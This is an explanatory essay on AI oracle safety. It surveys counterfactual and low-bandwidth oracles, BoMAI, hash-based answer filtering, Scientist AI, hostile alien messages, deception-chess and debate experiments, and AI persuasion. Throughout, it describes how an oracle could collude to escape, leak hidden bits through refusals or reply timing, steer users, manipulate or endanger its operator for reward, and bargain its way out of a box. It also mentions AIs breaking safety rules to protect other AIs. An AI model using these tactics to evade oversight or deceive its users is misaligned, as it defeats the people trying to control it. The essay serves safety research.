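*Oracle paper* also raises a more speculative worry, that oracles could help one another escape without exchanging messages. An oracle might reason that other oracles think as it does, so if it gives an answer that helps oracles escape, an earlier one probably did too and may be about to free it. Limiting an oracle's rewards to one episode doesn't clearly rule this out, because the rescue could come just before the oracle shuts down.

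### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its forecast, but its users do read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the difference this makes by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If nobody sees the forecasts, the profits are 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see a forecast, the company makes 70% of the profit it would have made otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

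The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts people saw stayed above zero, because when people read even a perfect counterfactual forecast, the actual profit is 30% higher than predicted. An oracle rewarded for what happens after people read its forecast would predict 10.5 for the same company, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. This prediction is *self-fulfilling*, meaning it comes true because people read it.

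Self-fulfilling predictions are most worrying when an oracle can choose among several. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle answers 10%, the investors hold back and 10% becomes correct. If it answers 90%, the startup attracts enough money and effort to make 90% correct. An answer of 80% would also come true, though only precariously. Because all three answers are accurate, an oracle rewarded for accuracy can decide what happens to the startup by choosing among them.

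Such an oracle might learn to favour whichever future is easiest to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests testing for this by telling the model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. If it keeps predicting simple experiments, it may be favouring futures that are easier to predict.

The counterfactual oracle would avoid the choice by telling the founder her chance of success if nobody had read an answer, say 40%. Heitzig objects that this "describes the wrong world", since the founder knew when she asked that she would read the answer. The objection is strong in her case but much weaker for someone who wants a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that predictions of future risks ought to be self-negating. If the oracle forecasts a flood and the town builds a barrier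 in time, the forecast is useful even though no flood comes.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also changes the design so that answers are erased only in the imaginary world the AI uses for planning. Users never lose an answer, but the designers must specify that imaginary world, which is hard to do with a neural network trained in the usual way.

Heitzig would rather let the answer influence people but take away the oracle's choice of answer. A rule fixed in advance determines the range of probabilities the oracle reports. In the startup example, the procedure starts at 40%, the chance of success if the oracle gives no answer. A predictor estimates that announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%. Announcing 31% would lead to about 23%, then 17%, and so on down towards 10%. The oracle reports the whole range from 10% to 40%. The true chance will lie within this range whichever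 part of it the founder believes, provided that announcing a higher number never leads to a lower chance than announcing a lower number, and that announcing a range never leads to a more extreme chance than announcing the single numbers in it would.

The range leaves out 80% and 90% because nobody starting from 40% would reach them. A different version includes every self-fulfilling answer. It treats them all equally, but its range of 10% to 90% gives the founder very little information. The rule also depends on estimates of how people would react to announcements the oracle never makes, and only the estimate for the announcement it does make can be tested. Heitzig leaves open how to make the other estimates, and a dishonest predictor could shift the range by distorting them.

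### Counting the oracle's choices

A *low-bandwidth oracle* may only pick from a short list of answers that people fix in advance and believe to be safe. People always read the answer, and the reward depends on what happens afterwards.

If an oracle must choose each reply from a list of 2^k answers, each reply can convey up to k bits, so a list of 32 answers allows 5 bits. Over m questions, the oracle can produce 2^(km) different series of replies, which is km bits. A yes-or-no oracle conveys at most one bit per reply, but over 8,000 questions it can convey 8,000 bits, or 1,000 bytes, which is enough for a short program. Somebody who wanted a dangerous program could extract it one bit at a time through ordinary "yes" or "no" replies.

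Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a case in which people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. They ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can check the first half before asking for the second, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down, and it gains nothing from what happens later. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message that gets both of them released. The safe limit therefore applies to the total length of everything people read before they can check any of it.

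Short answers can still be very useful, since about 20 bits are enough to choose among a million research projects. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names along with one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle if its project did better. The users don't have to define success in advance, because a capable oracle can predict how they will judge it. This also gives the oracle a reason to name the project whose results will look best to them, which may not be the best project.

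Low-bandwidth oracles can make self-fulfilling predictions too. If people ask which of five shares will rise the most, investors may buy the one the oracle names and so make it rise the most. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers.

The number of bits measures how much choice the oracle has, and even a choice among a few answers can do harm. A *Contest* commenter describes users asking which course of action to take when a hostile AI is about to appear. If one option would stop the hostile AI, which would otherwise give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different option. A short list of allowed answers is therefore safe only if people could accept the consequences of every answer on it.

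### Steering people by refusing to answer

People can remove the oracle's choice of answer by asking only questions whose answers are predetermined, but the oracle can still choose when to withhold them. Fischer called this "strategic non-cooperation". In the three-variable example, a single refusal led the users to a different solution. On a larger scale, an oracle that gave only correct answers could still refuse to design one kind of machine until its users gave up and asked for another kind that suited it better.

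An oracle that knows the answers to 100 questions can choose whether to answer or refuse each one. This gives it 2^100 possible patterns, about 10^30, so it can convey 100 bits, as many as if it had answered 100 yes-or-no questions however it liked.

Fischer suggested committing in advance to a plan for which questions to ask. The plan may depend on earlier answers, but nobody may improvise after a refusal. He also suggested that people stop using an AI they suspect of withholding answers. The strictest version of both remedies is a fixed list of 100 questions that ends at the first refusal. The oracle can then refuse at any one of the 100 questions or never, so there are 101 possible outcomes and its refusals can convey less than 7 bits of information.

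The rule is much more practical for easy questions than for the hard ones people would build an oracle to answer, because honest failures also end the session. Suppose an honest oracle can't solve 5% of the questions. It would answer about 19 on average before its first failure, and its chance of finishing the list would be about 0.6%. If people waited for the third refusal before stopping, the chance would rise to about 12%, but the oracle could then choose among 166,751 possible outcomes, enough to convey just over 17 bits.

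The oracle may also be able to choose when to reply. If an answer can arrive in any of 60 distinguishable seconds, or not at all, each question has 61 possible outcomes, and 100 questions allow about 593 bits. Releasing every answer at a fixed deadline, as Fischer recommends, reduces this to 100 bits, and also stopping at the first refusal reduces it to less than 7.

Users might replace an oracle that refused and continue with the list, which helps if the new oracle has different aims. But each replacement gets another chance to refuse, and one commenter worried that new oracles might continue the scheme of discarded ones. Fischer also acknowledged that a fixed plan could severely handicap the users. Researchers usually decide what to ask next after seeing what failed, and a fixed plan would have to anticipate every such decision.

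### A boxed agent that cares about one episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove an AI's reason for influencing the outside world. Their AI, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0.

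BoMAI maximises its reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that episode's reward. Even if it could work out exactly how to take over the world, doing so would therefore not increase the reward it maximises.

Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. BoMAI has to learn what determines its rewards, and it might infer that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory rather than the number the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well. But under the memory theory, BoMAI could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the box that later changed the stored number.

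To discourage such theories, the design gives a model less initial weight the more memory it uses to compute what happens during an episode. A model in which outside events affect the current reward must track the outside world as well as the room, which should take more memory. If each extra unit of memory halves the weight, a model that uses 100 extra units starts with 2^100 times less weight, other things being equal.

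Cohen and colleagues prove that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly come to use only models in which outside effects of its actions can't change its reward. The proof assumes that the dangerous models need more memory. Their evidence for this is that successful AI programs on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger test environments, which is suggestive but far from the case that matters. They also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who controls some of the early episodes. The algorithm can't be used in practice because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

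In the online discussion *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano criticized the word "eventually." He argued that a false model loses credibility whenever its predictions fail, so BoMAI could act on such a model only a limited number of times even without the memory penalty. A theorem about the long run therefore doesn't show that the penalty is needed, and a single dangerous episode before the guarantee applies might be a catastrophe. Cohen replied that, under his proof, BoMAI rejects dangerous models without having to try them first. He acknowledged that he could make only informal claims about the period before the guarantee applies.

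Dai raised a problem that would remain even in the long run. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. The right answer is "yes", but the operator would then leave, and BoMAI would earn nothing for the rest of the episode. If ten exchanges were left, each worth up to one point, BoMAI could earn up to ten points by saying "no". Dai also pointed out that BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the maximum reward.

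Cohen accepted that the operator can reward only answers that sound plausible. As a possible improvement, he described giving the operator a random prediction task after each answer and rewarding the AI according to the accuracy of the operator's prediction. This seems better than rewarding plausibility, but the AI would then aim to help with the prediction task, which might have little to do with the original question. BoMAI addresses the AI's incentive to affect the world outside the room, but it doesn't protect the operator inside from the AI.

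### Allowing only a random sample of answers

In 2024 Fischer proposed a way to use an untrusted optimiser, an AI that searches for answers that score well on some measure. Many answers may be good enough, and the AI could pick one that also serves a hidden aim. Fischer suggested forbidding most of the good answers at random, in the hope that the ban includes all the dangerous ones.

People choose a random *hash function*, a short program that gives every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. They accept an answer only if it is good enough and its number is 0. About one good answer in m qualifies. If D of the good answers are dangerous, the chance that at least one of them qualifies is at most D/m.

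Suppose there are 10^30 good answers, a million of them dangerous, and people set m to 10^15. About 10^15 good answers would remain, and the chance that any of them was dangerous would be at most one in a billion. However, the AI would have to search more. If it could only find good answers one at a time, it would need about 10^15 attempts to find one that qualified.

The method depends on dangerous answers being rare. Fischer argues that they must be, because an answer has to be very finely tuned to serve as a plan for taking over the world. A critic replied that an answer can be dangerous because of something it leaves out. In his example, people ask for a plan to cure cancer and get one that is sound except that it omits changing a database's default password. Strangers then find the database and copy the AI from it.

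Fischer answered that ordinary security precautions can deal with ordinary mistakes, and that removing a superintelligent adversary's special tricks would still be a great advance. This is a fair defence if the omissions are accidental, but an adversarial AI could choose a flawed plan deliberately. If 1% of all good plans have a security gap, about 1% of the permitted plans have one too, so with 10^15 permitted plans the AI would have ten trillion flawed ones to choose from. The risk would fall to about 1% only if a single permitted plan remained, and narrowing the set that far might well leave none.

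People also have to choose m without knowing how many good or dangerous answers there are. If the AI found nothing, they would be tempted to lower m and try again. A deceptive AI could refuse until m was small enough for some dangerous answers to qualify. At m = 1,000, about a thousand of the million dangerous answers would. Fischer recognised this danger and suggested comparing several AIs, which works unless they all adopt the same strategy.

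### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build a powerful predictor that has no aims. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop this *Scientist AI* (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the design, in which a world model produces theories to explain data and a second system uses those theories to answer questions.

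*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team led by Bengio, gives a more formal version. Engineers train a Predictor towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the evidence. They may not use any training signal that depends on the consequences of its answers. For example, they could not choose one version of the Predictor over another on the grounds that its forecasts had led customers to spend more. Like the counterfactual oracle's reward, this rule stops readers' reactions from affecting what the AI learns, but without erasing any answers.

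A separate part, called the Scaffold, decides which predictions to release. If several self-fulfilling predictions are consistent, the Scaffold must choose one using criteria that people wrote in advance and others can audit. One suggested criterion is a lower probability of harm. Heitzig offers his range of probabilities as a rule that requires no judgement, though he notes that the Scaffold is supposed to release a single output.

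The Predictor could also supervise AIs that act. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch, and the Predictor would first estimate the likely consequences. Heitzig suggests that a range of probabilities would help. If the limit for serious harm were 1%, people could allow a patch with an estimated risk of 0.1% to 0.5%, block one at 2% to 5%, and investigate further if the range were 0.5% to 3%.

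The most important doubt, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* itself raises, is whether removing every explicit reward for consequences is enough to prevent hidden goals. *AI Safety* suggests that AI systems may already pick up human drives by learning to continue human writing, and that this could explain why some have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. Scientist AI is meant to avoid imitating such drives, but people would need to test whether a trained Predictor had avoided them. The Bayesian posterior can also be wrong without any deception if the data are poor or the Predictor doesn't consider the right theory.

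People could also turn a harmless predictor into an agent. One *Contest* entrant proposed asking an oracle what a committee would recommend doing next, carrying out the recommendation, and repeating the process. The oracle would only make predictions, but the whole system would act in the world. Its safety would depend on the committee's recommendations and on how quickly people could stop it.

LawZero announced the new mathematical framework in July in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Two weeks later, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) profiled the group, whose leaders still "hope to create" a safe model. The case for Scientist AI is therefore mainly mathematical so far. Critics doubt that it would work as cleanly in practice and fear that it will arrive too late, because the most capable AI systems are improving quickly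 and are so expensive to match.

In their work on impossibility results, Mattsson and colleagues question whether anyone could keep an oracle isolated and the only one of its kind. If one group can build an oracle, others probably can too. Mattsson and colleagues also ask why such a capable AI would not act directly or try to change its containment. That question is hardest to answer for an AI with goals, and the Scientist AI programme aims to build an AI without goals.

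Their other concern applies even to an oracle with no goals. Suppose it gives someone who seems to be a victim enough information to sabotage an attacker. The victim can now attack, so the advice has reversed the roles the oracle relied on when giving it. Limiting the length of the advice doesn't solve this, because their theorem that full help for a defender also fully helps an attacker holds for advice of any length, including a low-bandwidth oracle's. Bengio accepts that technical safety isn't enough. He told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and LawZero has appointed a board to help with such decisions.

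## Judging advice and messages that no formal check covers

Besides theorems and choices from a short list, people want explanations, plans and advice from an oracle. These come as long texts that no proof checker can accept or reject. The extreme case is a message from another civilisation. Its sender might be far more capable than its readers, who couldn't inspect the sender and wouldn't have chosen the subject.

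### A message that needs a computer to read it

Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argue that nobody can be certain of making a complex message from space safe. They begin with messages that people could study on paper. In one decoding challenge for people interested in alien signals, the message was a string of 1,902,341 bits, each standing for a black or white pixel. Once somebody has worked out the picture's dimensions, they can print it, and then only its meaning could do harm. A threat to blow up the sun tomorrow, for example, could cause panic whether or not it was true.

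People would need a computer to read a longer message with technical diagrams, equations and algorithms, and it would then be hard to separate reading the message from running it as a program. TeX, the typesetting system that many mathematicians use, is a full programming language, so a paper written in it is a program that produces pages. A sender would probably also compress a long message. Nobody could carry out billions of decompression steps by hand, so a computer would have to follow the sender's instructions before anyone could read the message.

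People could reduce this danger by writing their own decoder that only turns bits into pixels or letters. The decoder might still have bugs, and Hippke and Learned claim only that people can't be certain they are safe.

The physicist Richard Carrigan suggested studying such messages on isolated computers. Hippke and Learned reply with a story in which the message contains an AI that offers to answer questions. A government runs it in secret on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. The AI offers a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power. The trade seems fair, but once its keepers accept it, they have no obvious place to stop. One night the AI tells a guard that it can save his dying daughter. If news of the cure leaks out, a movement might form to free the AI, and a democratic government might find it hard to refuse. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will eventually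 get out, since there is some chance of escape in every period.

That conclusion also assumes that people never switch the machine off and don't keep improving its security. If the chance of escape were 0.1% a year, the total chance would take almost 700 years to reach 50%, and a ten-year experiment would carry a risk of about 1%. If the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never reach 2%.

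The story also depends on conversation with the AI. Hippke and Learned say that running the program without conversation would have no benefit, but a box that released only one checked bit about a theorem would be useful and would give the AI no way to bargain. Their argument is therefore a strong case against chatting with an alien program, but a much weaker case against using an isolated computer at all.

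Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message from space, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. They don't explain how they weighed a small chance of extinction against that benefit. A reader made this complaint in a comment on *Malware from Space* (2018), a post about their paper on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog.

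### Bait, copies and sceptics

*The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, by Turchin, describes how a message found in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) could work as an attack. The message would probably include a bright beacon to attract astronomers, an introduction to the sender's language, bait, plans for a simple computer, and a program to run on it. Only the program is essential. The computer could be as simple as a Turing machine, which people would easily recognise and could simulate on any laptop.

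Turchin lists four offers that a sender could use as bait, though any of them might be genuine. The sender could offer a cure for disease, promise power over everyone else who received the message, warn of an enemy and invite humanity into an alliance, or offer access to a galactic internet that needs special equipment.

Only one group has to fall for the bait. If 1,000 groups had a copy and each had a 1% chance of running it, the chance that at least one would run it is over 99.99%. Countries might also race to run it for fear that a rival would do so first. The existing SETI protocol makes this more likely, because astronomers who follow it will announce a confirmed signal promptly and openly. Turchin would keep the source and contents secret, forbid anyone to run programs or build machines from the message, and if necessary jam the signal with a satellite. He thinks the safest course would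 be to stop searching until humanity has its own advanced AI that could recognise an attack.

Turchin also argues that dangerous messages could be common even if dangerous civilisations are rare. An AI that spreads by radio would devote much of its resources to transmitting, while humanity spends almost nothing on sending messages to the stars. He estimates that a civilisation taken over like this would send about ten million times as many signals as a healthy one. One such civilisation among ten million healthy ones would then account for half of all signals. The estimate is rough, since it extrapolates from humanity's budget to everyone else's, but it shows that knowing how many civilisations are friendly is little help in judging who sent a particular message.

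This makes one of his other arguments less convincing. He suggests that a civilisation with a 1% chance of survival should run an alien AI that is equally likely to save or destroy it, because doing so would raise its chance of survival fiftyfold. The arithmetic is right, but by his own reasoning about transmitters, a message that contains a program is more suspicious than an ordinary one. People would therefore need a reason to put the chance of rescue as high as 50%.

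In Turchin's scenario, people would read the alien message's instructions and run the program on purpose. Sceptics have mostly attacked the idea that a signal could infect a computer by itself. Their objections seem right, but his scenario doesn't need automatic infection. Programmers told Carrigan that computers keep data and programs in separate parts of memory, and that aliens couldn't guess the details of human programming languages. Commenters on *Malware from Space* added that nobody can write an attack on an operating system without a copy to study, and that even a sender at a nearby star would be working from information many years old.

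Others don't think the danger is worth acting on. Turchin reports that the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak knows about the risk but doesn't consider it serious, and that another writer, Penny, sees no reason to stop listening when nobody can work out the probability. Schneier responded only that people are "more likely to be enslaved by malicious AIs". Turchin concludes that the necessary conditions are not very likely to occur together, but recommends precautions because the result could be extinction.

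### Sorting an invented message

The following message is made up for illustration, and so is the procedure for sorting it. Suppose astronomers receive a signal that uses pictures and simple sums to teach its notation, then continues with four parts:

1. A proof, 30 million lines long, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.
2. A prediction that a particular star will dim by 3% for two days, starting on a date eight months away.
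3. A program that the sender says will answer questions.
4. A warning to stop all experiments with a certain particle, with a long argument.

People should first store the raw signal and decode it with software they wrote themselves. If a part can't be read without the sender's software, they should treat it as a program, whatever its label says. Different checks then apply to the four parts:

| Part | Available check | Unknown even after a pass | When to leave it alone |
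|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A small proof checker | Why the sender chose this theorem | The proof would reveal a dangerous method |
| Prediction | Watch the star | Whether the sender means well | The test requires building something from the message |
| Program | None that covers everything it might do | Almost everything | By default |
| Warning | Tests of its factual claims | Whether obeying it is good for people | Its case rests on claims nobody can test |

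The proof is the easiest part to judge. People can write the theorem, Goldbach's conjecture, in formal language themselves and run a checker without looking at the proof's 30 million lines. A proof that computers can factor huge numbers quickly would be riskier, because it might contain the method. One of Schneier's readers pointed out that even a well-meaning civilisation could wreck the encryption that trade depends on by sharing such a method.

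The prediction can be excellent evidence that the sender knew something. If a star like this one has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of dimming on those dates by coincidence, a correct prediction multiplies the odds that the sender knew something, rather than guessed, by 1,000. But a hostile sender could make the same prediction as a friendly one, so people who thought the two were equally likely before the star dimmed should still think so afterwards. The sender might also have caused the dimming, since a civilisation near the star could move something huge in front of it on schedule.

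People should not run the program, because they cannot reliably tell whether it is harmless. They lose little by waiting, since they can store the program until they have better ways of examining it. Waiting could be more harmful if a catastrophe were imminent, but a warning in the message would be poor evidence of that, because a hostile sender would write the same thing.

People can try to make the case for the warning without relying on the sender. If cosmic rays have been producing the same particle in the atmosphere for billions of years, the warning is probably false. If physicists can't settle the matter, it is sensible to compare how much harm each response would do. Postponing one experiment for a few years does little harm and is reversible, so even weak evidence might justify it. Closing every laboratory would require evidence that people had found independently. Turchin notes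 that a warning like this could be a trick to deprive humanity of a technology.

The valid proof and the dimming of the star don't justify trusting the warning, because a sender who wanted people to obey a false warning would also have good reason to put two true statements before it.

### An adviser who may want the player to lose

People train AI on their own writing, which describes human beings and their computers. The best objection to the idea of malware in alien messages, that aliens lack this information, therefore doesn't apply to AI. Such an AI will also give far more advice than any alien. Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, proposed studying how to judge such advice in chess, where machines are already much better than people and everybody can see who won.

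Their design uses four AI players. A weak player faces an opponent of equal strength and gets help from an oracle that plays far better than either. At the start, a random draw gives the player either a friendly oracle, which tries to help it win, or a hostile one, which tries to make it lose. The player knows the odds of the draw but not which oracle it got. Before each of the player's moves, the oracle suggests one or more options, perhaps with reasons. All the players would learn by playing huge numbers of games, as DeepMind's program AlphaZero did, and humans could later take the weak player's place.

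The hostile oracle has to find moves that look good but turn out badly later, because the player would stop listening if it recommended terrible ones. The best move sometimes looks bizarre, so the friendly oracle may have to suggest a slightly worse one that the player can understand. The hostile oracle can also say anything the friendly one says to prove its good intentions.

Miller and colleagues wanted to measure the lowest probability of the oracle being friendly at which listening to it is worthwhile. They would consider it worse news for AI safety if the player ignored every oracle below 40% than if the threshold were 20%. To see whether the advice has any effect, they would have the player choose a move first, then either keep it or switch to one the oracle suggested.

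People should sometimes follow advice they mostly distrust. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors and only the oracle knows which. A player who guesses wins 10% of the time. If the oracle has a 20% chance of being friendly, a player who obeys it wins 20% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a chess player who is about to lose anyway. Opening a wrong door does no harm beyond missing the prize, so the example doesn't justify following doubtful advice when a mistake could be a disaster.

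Nobody appears to have published results from the four-AI version. In November 2023, members of LessWrong tried something similar with human advisers. *Deception Chess* describes the first game, in which a player named Alex faced a chess program. The program was officially rated 1600, but the organiser thought its true rating was 1200 to 1300. Alex had one honest adviser and two who were trying to make him lose. The organiser very roughly estimated the human participants' ratings at between 800 and 1600 on the US Chess Federation's scale, where a strong club player might have 1800.

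Alex won. Afterwards he put a 70% probability on one of the deceivers being the honest adviser. That deceiver had planned to give good advice until Alex trusted him and then betray him, but the computer played so badly that the game ended first. The deceiver had also talked Alex out of a promising queen move by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Analysis after the game showed that it could have been, so the lie may have saved Alex's queen. The honest adviser recommended a sound simplifying sacrifice, but everyone was too suspicious to accept it.

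In the second game, a beginner played a program with an official rating of 1400, with three advisers rated about 1900 on Chess.com. One of the two deceivers urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player was short of time and took the rook, which let the program take his queen. Checkmate followed twelve moves later. Afterwards, he was sure that this deceiver had been lying, and he identified the other deceiver with 90% confidence.

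The two games suggest that judging the adviser and judging the advice are different skills, since one player won while trusting a liar and the other lost despite recognising the liars. The evidence is weak, because there were only two games and the beginner was also confused about chess notation. Alex said he had concentrated on the moves and found it much easier to recognise a good one than to think of it himself. That worked when the advisers were only a little stronger than he was. In the second game, where the gap was wider, the advisers could hardly discuss anything more than a move or two ahead, and they appealed to general principles that anyone could invoke.

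In *AI debate*, a related exercise from the same month, volunteers questioned two imaginary AIs whose replies were written by a human. One volunteer, with a chess rating of about 1450, asked both AIs several careful questions and bluffed about which move he was considering. He still chose the deceptive AI, with 75% confidence. A chess program judged that the honest AI's move gave him an advantage worth two pawns and the deceptive AI's move an equally large disadvantage. Two moves he had thought of on his own would have left the game level, so he would have done better without any advice. All his attempts to trap the AIs concerned one reply by the opponent, and he never asked about the reply that refuted the deceptive AI's move.

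### Debate before a weaker judge

The honest AI in that exercise had identified the flaw in its rival's move, but it was allowed to answer only the questions it was asked. In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers, and each can attack the other's case before the judge decides. Researchers usually compare this with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Consultancy resembles a boxed oracle more closely than debate does, except that experimenters typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

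*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. The researchers collected 507 human judgements about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror images of ordinary molecules). Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange, and chose again. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

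Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This is evidence that an opponent helps, but the debate group also started ten points lower, and a group that starts unusually low tends to improve somewhat anyway. Judges were still not very accurate after a debate, since someone who knew only a judge's verdict could be about 58% confident in it, and guessing would score 50%. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related question instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but they found no statistical evidence that this was more than chance.

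An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found the same pattern with claims about COVID-19. Human judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. The most worrying drop, from 65.5% to 52.6%, was among judges who held mainstream beliefs and met a consultant who disagreed with them.

A stronger consultant may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often, whether or not the consultants were right, and so became less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* summarises another study, in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

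If people can't read every answer, they might use a weaker, trusted AI as the judge. The evidence that this works is mixed. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall might be due to chance. Most AI judges did not improve nearly as much as humans did.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weak AI judge a stronger AI's solutions. It used programming tasks and logic puzzles, for which a computer can confirm the right answer. One strong AI proposed and defended a solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. In some runs the proposer argued alone, and in others a second strong AI criticised the solution or agreed with it. The judge was scored out of 100, with equal weight on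 recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of strong and weak models and made no difference in the other two.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might name an input that made a program fail, and the judge could work through it. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge only noted that the two speakers disagreed. Nearly all the benefit came from the first criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable in any pairing.

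Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few for a general rule, but the explanation fits the chess games. Criticism helps when it points to something the judge can check. People can therefore handle long advice by asking a second AI for the single most important error and then testing that one point. If nobody can test it, the judge must again decide whom to believe.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having the two AIs work through their disagreement together instead of arguing. This beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge and did slightly worse with stronger ones. Checking an agreed answer is apparently easier for weak judges than judging a sophisticated argument. The method seems risky for untrusted oracles, though, because two AIs with the same hidden aim could easily agree.

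### Being convinced

Debate is supposed to work because a lie is harder to defend than the truth when a clever opponent attacks it. Without an opponent, an AI's persuasiveness is only weak evidence that it is right, and there is now good evidence that AI is very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the main experiment, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again.

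The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but the AIs still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. In a later experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking with a professional fundraiser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, while talking with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

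The AIs seem to have won by writing more, and faster. They wrote almost 300 words per reply, nearly instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Opinions moved most in conversations with many factual claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People could hardly tell the difference, as a persuader's share of false claims had almost no connection with whether listeners thought they had been lied to (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means none and 1 a perfect match).

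Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But the influence fades too late to protect someone who has to decide today whether to build a machine or release an AI.

The experiments measured changes of opinion on political questions, which mostly have no right answer, so they don't show how often an AI could convince people of a definite falsehood. But they do show why being convinced is weak evidence that a claim is true. Suppose an oracle could convince its users of a true claim 90% of the time and a false one 80% of the time. If a claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, being convinced should raise a user's confidence in it only from 50% to about 53%. If the oracle was equally convincing for true and false claims, the user's confidence shouldn't rise at all.

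This is a good reason to limit the length and speed of an oracle's answers even when nobody suspects a hidden code. A user who gets ten claims and a week to check them can look some of them up, but can only form an impression of 40 claims received in 15 minutes. Short answers still aren't safe, because the restricted AI was as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

### When several oracles agree

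Nick Bostrom has suggested building several oracles with slightly different programs and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. Nobody would have to judge an argument, and the method would be very useful if the oracles made their mistakes independently.

If three oracles answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, all three are right on 72.9% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.1%. They therefore agree on 73% of questions, and when they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.1/73, or about 0.14%.

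Now suppose a shared flaw, such as the same mistake in their training data, misleads every oracle on 5% of questions. Each oracle also makes enough separate mistakes to be wrong 10% of the time, as before, so people who tested it alone would find it just as reliable.

| Number of oracles that all agree | Chance of error, separate mistakes only | Chance of error, with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
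| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 3 in 10 billion | 8.3% |

With the shared flaw, agreement among ten oracles is worse evidence than agreement among three. The oracles always agree when the flaw misleads them, but when it doesn't, ten oracles often fail to agree because one has made a separate mistake. Adding oracles therefore eliminates many of the unanimous right answers but none of the shared errors, so a unanimous answer is more likely to be wrong.

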